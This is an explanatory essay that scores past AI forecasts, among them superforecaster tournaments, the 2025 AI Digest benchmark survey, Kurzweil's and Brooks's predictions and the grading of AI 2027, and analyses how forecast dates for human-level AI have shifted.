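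The percentages for the three tests need a different reading, because the participants gave a range of possible scores and the institute looked up the actual score afterwards. Each percentage is presumably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's percentages would vary widely around an average of 50%, sometimes reaching 7% or 93%, so a single 7% would be unremarkable. But all three superforecaster figures are about 20% or less, which suggests that the superforecasters' ranges were too low.

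The experts were clearly less surprised than the superforecasters on these AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The institute compares this gap to the difference between a median performer and one slightly above the median.

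Part of the explanation may be that the experts expected more progress in everything. The superforecasters' median estimate for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was only 0.01 million. The experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, which counts against the idea that participants simply underestimated all new technology.

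Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and they would be little help in anticipating a sudden change.

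The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's answer. It was perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than predicting that the trend would continue.

The institute had hoped to use accuracy on these questions to judge whose long-term risk estimates to trust. But it found that the most accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100 than the least accurate.

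### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. They expected human-level AI unusually soon, so they were more representative of people excited or worried about AI than of AI researchers as a whole.

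Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Participants could add a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and between 111 and 149 did so for each question. The last column gives the share of those ranges that contained the answer.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
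|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
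| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second comes from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The median was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. The ranges were also sensible. On average, 81% of them held across the five benchmarks, almost exactly what the participants claimed. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the figure for that test may be out of date.)

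The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by accident. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3's announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the combined median was almost perfect. The RE-Bench result rests on only five of the test's seven tasks and on one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

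The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The three companies' annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) was nearly twice the median forecast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the $30.4 billion the companies reached. Participants also expected much more public concern about technology than the polls recorded.

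The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By Epoch AI's reading, all three happened. The three probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Many participants had not expected a model to give people with only basic training useful help towards such weapons. (A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.)

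The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. More than 300 experts take part, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month they answer new questions, mostly about the years 2026 to 2040, so few can be scored yet.

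One forecast has already turned out too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that the panel made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

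The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, this part of the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five and 14% means about two. The reader adds that when the panel was answering, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and they had solved three different problems between them. The problems also change each quarter, and a later set may be harder. But the question concerns the best score by any model, so the final answer can't fall below 33%, and the forecast for 2026 was certainly too low.

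Another of the panel's questions may soon be answered. In a wave published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the institute's summary for making the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did, though Good Judgment is a forecasting company with an interest in the answer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the institute announced probable parity, meaning it could no longer distinguish the scores of AI systems from those of skilled people.

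*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters from Metaculus finished ahead of a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to show that the professionals were better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has since made forecasts that can soon be checked, including some about how long a task AI systems can complete.

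### A steady bias or a few shared surprises

Machines did better than forecasters expected in most of the large benchmark forecasting errors since 2021. These errors may suggest that forecasters are now too cautious, whereas the field's founders were too hopeful, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate surprises there were.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together because one new model can raise them all. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite closely correlated with scores on the other three tests in the survey, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. In the 2022 survey, ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine milestones that came early, so those five were largely a single surprise.

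Suppose forecasters give each of four outcomes a 10% chance, about what the superforecasters gave on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. If the outcomes are independent, all four will happen only once in 10,000 tries, so seeing them all happen would be strong evidence that the forecasts were bad. If all four depend only on whether language models improve quickly, they will happen together once in ten tries, and the forecasters may just have been unlucky. The AI questions fall between these two cases, since a model can improve at reading without winning a medal in mathematics.

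The exercises also overlap. The 2022 survey and the 2022 tournament both took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so both sets of forecasters were wrong about the same events. Perhaps three developments account for the errors since 2021: the jump in test scores by June 2022, the chatbots that followed, and the later models that work through a problem at length before answering. If each surprise were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four.

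The timing of the misses is better evidence of a real fault in the forecasting. When the 2022 tournament began, the results of Steinhardt's contest were just coming in, and they showed that forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. The superforecasters in the tournament then set their ranges too low on the same two tests. Bad luck can explain a first miss, but a second after such a clear warning suggests that the superforecasters were slow to adjust. Planned Obsolescence reports Steinhardt's view that machine-learning researchers did reasonably well on these two questions.

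The 2016 survey, the pooled results from Metaculus and the 2025 survey are evidence against a general bias towards caution. The 2016 survey was about right on the overall pace, and the 2025 survey's median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly exact on two other tests. The 2025 participants were also a different kind of group, since they had chosen to follow a newsletter about AI progress and most expected a lot of it. The LEAP experts, a broader group, made their low forecast for programming almost a year after the 2025 survey opened.

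Among the 2025 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. So there is good evidence that many forecasters underestimated language models between 2021 and 2023, but only weak evidence that forecasters in general still tend to underestimate them. This evidence is not enough to work out how many years to subtract from a forecast date.

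### Why a test score is not a practical effect

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and have little idea what the machine will change. Benchmarks need problems that a program can mark, so the problems are usually self-contained and have definite answers. Much work has neither feature. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair a software fault from a description of it. A programmer at work may first have to find out which of several complaints matters, ask a customer what went wrong, and decide whether the repair is worth the risk of breaking something else.

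RE-Bench comes closer to real research, since its tasks include improving a program's speed and training a small language model. But Epoch AI points out that even these tasks are tidy and give the system quick feedback. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A system that scores above 1 has beaten the human experts' baseline on these tasks, but this does not show that a laboratory could replace its researchers.

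Companies also work to raise their scores on well-known tests. Some of the 2025 participants forecast rapid progress on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, since developers often quote that test when they announce a model. This work can raise a score faster than it improves the ability the test was meant to measure. It also makes benchmark scores easier to forecast than practical effects.

Prieto considered whether his results fitted a pattern in which AI does surprisingly well on tests but affects the world less than people expect. He had doubts, mainly because the measures were poor. The 2025 survey does not fit this pattern well either. Its participants predicted test results fairly accurately but greatly underestimated AI revenue, which suggests that AI became useful, or at least attractive to buyers, faster than even these enthusiasts expected.

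Revenue is an imperfect measure too, because a company may buy a system hoping for savings that never come. Epoch AI suggests that the participants did worse on practical effects partly because they had less data for projecting a trend. A benchmark may have a series of scores from earlier models, but few comparable series exist for how much work AI does, how many attacks it assists or how much research it speeds up. Without such data, forecasters have to rely more on judgment, as the panels of the 1960s did.

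## Long-range forecasts since 1990 and how their dates have moved

Many of the dates forecast for human-level AI since 1990 are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But some forecasters also predicted what would happen before then, and readers can check those predictions now. Others have given a date more than once, which shows whether they now expect human-level AI sooner or later than they did before.

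### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), where he counted 147 and called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for things he thought were only a few years away, because the book had made its predictions in terms of decades. In another count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he listed only 108 predictions from the book and put 102 in the top two classes.

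For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. He asked on LessWrong and a futurology forum, where readers were unlikely to be hostile to the subject, and nine people produced 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group came from Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work.

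According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, judges were told to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and not to mark him down for obvious predictions. But they had to consider what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words such as "routinely", and they could not give him the benefit of the doubt when a sentence was ambiguous. The nine volunteers assessed the statements in random order, while the Youtopia group could choose theirs. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

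| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% (correct or essentially correct) | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | About 24% | About 65% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and his judges' probably comes from how they interpreted his wording. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this true because people carried phones in their pockets, clipped music players to their sleeves and wore hearing aids with chips in them. A volunteer who considered what a reader in 1999 would have pictured could easily mark it false. Kurzweil also accused his critics of selection bias. He had some grounds for this, because one of them had listed five predictions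 as false and three as accurate, and ignored most of the others.

None of the percentages has a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody in the discussion under his post found a way to calculate what score chance would give. The total also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only correct prediction was that local roads would mostly stay the same.

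The accuracy rate the volunteers found still fell from 42% to about 24% as the horizon grew from ten years to twenty. Five statements in the 2019 set were false according to every judge who assessed them, and all five concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional images. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, seem to have come true a year late, but because of the pandemic rather than for Kurzweil's reasons.

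Some readers believe that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, he may have been a decade early, or he may have expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. His predictions for 2019 could show which is right, since most would come true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second. The same corrections would move his Turing test date from 2029, thirty years after the book, to 2039 or 2059. Yet Metaculus forecasters have given him a good chance of winning his bet on the 2029 date. One reader who had also graded Kurzweil's predictions found them much more accurate on software than on hardware and biology, so his overall score may be a poor guide to his date for AI.

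### Brooks's yearly scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected much slower progress. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks, who is the only grader, concludes in his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), that they have held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic".

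Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so only an early arrival can refute them. In 2018 he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is correct, but any share below 30% would have made it correct. His few predictions that something would happen *by* a given year are riskier and have done less well. For example, he expected paying passengers to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and they are not.

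Brooks's best-known success in AI is open to dispute. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. He counts large language models as that next big thing, because they became famous in 2023 and depend on a method from 2017, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. But language models are deep learning, so a strict judge could say that nothing beyond deep learning has emerged. Brooks is stricter about his prediction that a conversational agent with long-term memory would be in use by 2025. He marks it as too optimistic because language models lack a proper memory of past events. A judge more impressed by chatbots that keep notes about their users might have counted it as correct.

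In mid-2026, Brooks (2026) declared seven more of his predictions correct before their dates had arrived (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). One was that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He originally meant cars with no human help at all, but he now accepts services in which remote staff can intervene, which makes the event easier to achieve and his prediction more likely to fail. He still thinks it cannot happen in time, because the leading company expects to reach only ten cities in 2026. That argument is reasonable, but it is still a forecast. Nineteen predictions remain open, including five about things he does not expect in his lifetime.

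The scorecard is good evidence that robots and other physical machines arrive later than their makers promise. It contains little about programming or mathematics, where machines have recently improved fastest.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of programmers early in 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of that year. Its main author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, another author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, and he would not be surprised if the world moved more slowly than the story.

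In February 2026 these two authors graded the scenario's 2025 predictions for the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of events relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning that they kept up. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April and reached $500 billion in October. That rise took about six months instead of the predicted two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

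Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so they averaged within categories first to keep one subject from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average would have given a more favorable 75%, and the median is 84%. A harder choice concerned the length of programming task that AI can complete, which the research group METR measures. The scenario's published graph of expected growth in this length contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 104% when measured against the model the graph was meant to show.

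The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research did worst, with a pace of 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had come to believe that AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than the scenario had assumed. By the end of the year, the help had grown to about the level the scenario had assumed for the start, so the method recorded hardly any progress.

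They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train their models, which they concede was already true when they published it. They admit that the race between companies was closer than the story predicted, with the leader up to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo took 75% as his working figure. The group had stopped counting some predictions about computing power and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was far too high. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change in which predictions it graded. The group also found a clear miss in the story's prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026.

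A pace of 65% is far better than the 25% of Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which took forty years to come true instead of ten. If the 65% pace continued, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 would take 32, and the events the scenario sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace may not stay constant. The authors expect the growth of computing power to slow, which moves their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The first months of a scenario are also the easiest to predict, and this one is famous for its claims about 2027.

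### How far the dates have moved

The yearly shift of a revised forecast is the change in the forecast date divided by the number of years between the two statements. A shift of 0 means the date has not changed, 1 means AI stays equally far away, and a negative shift means the date has moved earlier. In 1962 Good expected his machine in 1978, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994, so his shift was (1994 − 1978) / (1970 − 1962) = 2. His expected wait grew from 16 years to about 24, or by one year for every year that passed.

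The largest series comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Grace began in 2016. The table lists the year in which the researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence reaches a 50% probability, based on the version of the question about tasks.

| Forecast | First date | Later date | Yearly shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 to 1970 | 1978 | 1994 | 2 |
| Kurzweil on the Turing test, 2002 to 2024 | 2029 | 2029 | 0 |
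| AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2059 | −0.3 |
| AI researchers, mid-2022 to October 2023 | 2059 | 2047 | About −10 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 to December 2024 | 2047 | 2042 | About −4 |
| Kokotajlo on automated programming, about three months to early 2026 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | −5 to −6 |

AI Impacts published the 2042 date in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, before most of the models that now write and repair software. Kokotajlo's forecast, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is for a narrower event, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to program. Dividing a modest change in a forecast date by a quarter of a year also produces a large yearly shift.

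Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. The site has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and a more demanding "general AI". The newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gave their dates in February 2026 as February 2028 and July 2033. On 26 July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. In less than six months, the date for weakly general AI had moved six months later and the date for general AI nine months earlier. The date for weakly general AI was also later than it had been in August 2025.

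The wording of the easier question may explain this. It requires one system to pass a particular form of Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and quickly learn an old video game. Models can improve a great deal without anyone arranging all four tests, and the likely date moves back until someone does. Forecasters may therefore expect more from AI than they did in 2025 and still expect this question to resolve later.

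### The effect of wording

Comparisons between different surveys are much less reliable than comparisons of the same question over time. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that expert medians fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. However, the post also gives 2033 as the Metaculus date, and 2060 is close to the researchers' answer in 2022, so it seems to be comparing the opinions of two different groups. The post also gives the date from the 2023 survey as 2040, when it was 2047.

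Changing the wording of a question can shift forecast dates more than several years of new developments. In the 2023 survey, the dates for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart, while the revision between 2022 and 2023 was only 12 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects and the overrepresentation of optimists among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

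Even the size of a revision depends on the question asked. Between the same two surveys, the date for the automation of all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116, a yearly shift of nearly −40, compared with −10 for tasks. But both revisions cut the remaining wait by about 35%, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. The respondents seem to have become more optimistic about both to the same degree, and the date for occupations moved further because it started further away.

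Respondents can also change between surveys. The 2023 survey went to researchers from six publication venues, up from two the year before. Opinions differ so widely that a new mix of respondents could move a median by years. In a 2025 survey cited in the same review, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

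### What a revision can prove

A new date does not show that the old one was a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. She knows that next year's models will either impress her, raising her estimate to 60%, or disappoint her, lowering it to 20%. If she thinks both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 40%, so her current forecast is sound even though she is certain to revise it.

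A forecast date can also move later simply because AI has not yet arrived. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, which makes her median 2037. If it has not arrived by the start of 2032, she considers it equally likely at any time in the remaining 15 years, and her median moves to the middle of 2039. Her yearly shift is 0.5, though she has kept her original view. A forecaster who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived, has a shift of 1. Good's shift of 2 needs another explanation. Perhaps he had come to think the problem was harder, or had guessed twice without comparing the answers.

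A forecaster who revises her forecast may be following her colleagues or the newspapers, so a revision doesn't show that she has learned anything. The sequence of revisions is more informative than any one of them, because if a forecaster uses evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way her probabilities will move next. The researchers' dates have moved closer three times in a row, which suggests that the researchers absorbed the news too slowly. But the same few language models prompted both of the large revisions, so these are weak evidence that the researchers are habitually slow to update.

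*AI 2027*'s forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. This could mean that the forecasters respond quickly to evidence, or that their method is unstable. In their latest update, three ways of estimating when AI will automate programming gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

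They also changed what they are forecasting. They now assume that progress is as fast as is technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Only some of them had assumed this before, so the old and new dates are not quite comparable. If a government does intervene, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts.

### Too late, or too early again

Some people now criticise the forecasters of the 2010s and early 2020s for putting human-level AI too far away. The best example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, made when she was at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, an average shift of five years earlier per year.

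In a later review of Cotra's method, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander finds that she came close on spending and the price of computing but was wrong about how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. She had assumed 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies the effect of the same hardware by 3.7, and 200% multiplies it by 243. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made. Cotra had said she was least sure of this part.

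Some of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the forecasts as almost entirely right, though its writer, Alexander, also co-wrote *AI 2027*. The exceptions include Kokotajlo's predictions that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected more AI propaganda than there was.

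The reply to this criticism is that nobody has shown the dates to be wrong. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress failed, but 2050 has not arrived. Researchers who replace 2059 with 2042 no longer believe the first date, but the second could prove less accurate. The critics have shown only that some measurable steps came sooner than these forecasters expected.

Other critics think that recent short-range forecasts repeat the mistakes of the 1960s. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, and Musk has since moved the date to the end of 2026. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. The forecast failed even though by AGI he meant an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does, which is much less than most people mean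 by the term.

Defenders of early dates can answer that the better forecasts differ in form from Simon's and Minsky's. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gives AGI about a 50% chance by 2030, and the forecasting group Samotsvety gives it about 28%. If both mean the same thing by AGI and it does not arrive by then, their Brier scores will be 0.25 and 0.08. If it does, they will be 0.25 and 0.52. *AI 2027* also included figures that could be proved wrong within a year, and its writers then checked them.

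Intermediate predictions answer the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about optimism. Early successes misled the field's founders, and checking intermediate predictions can't settle whether today's successes will lead to general intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect equally fast progress on benchmarks and still disagree about human-level AI, because some think benchmarks are less relevant to it. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, which forecasts human-level AI later than he does. Both could correctly predict every benchmark score up to 2030 and still disagree by many years about when human-level AI will arrive.
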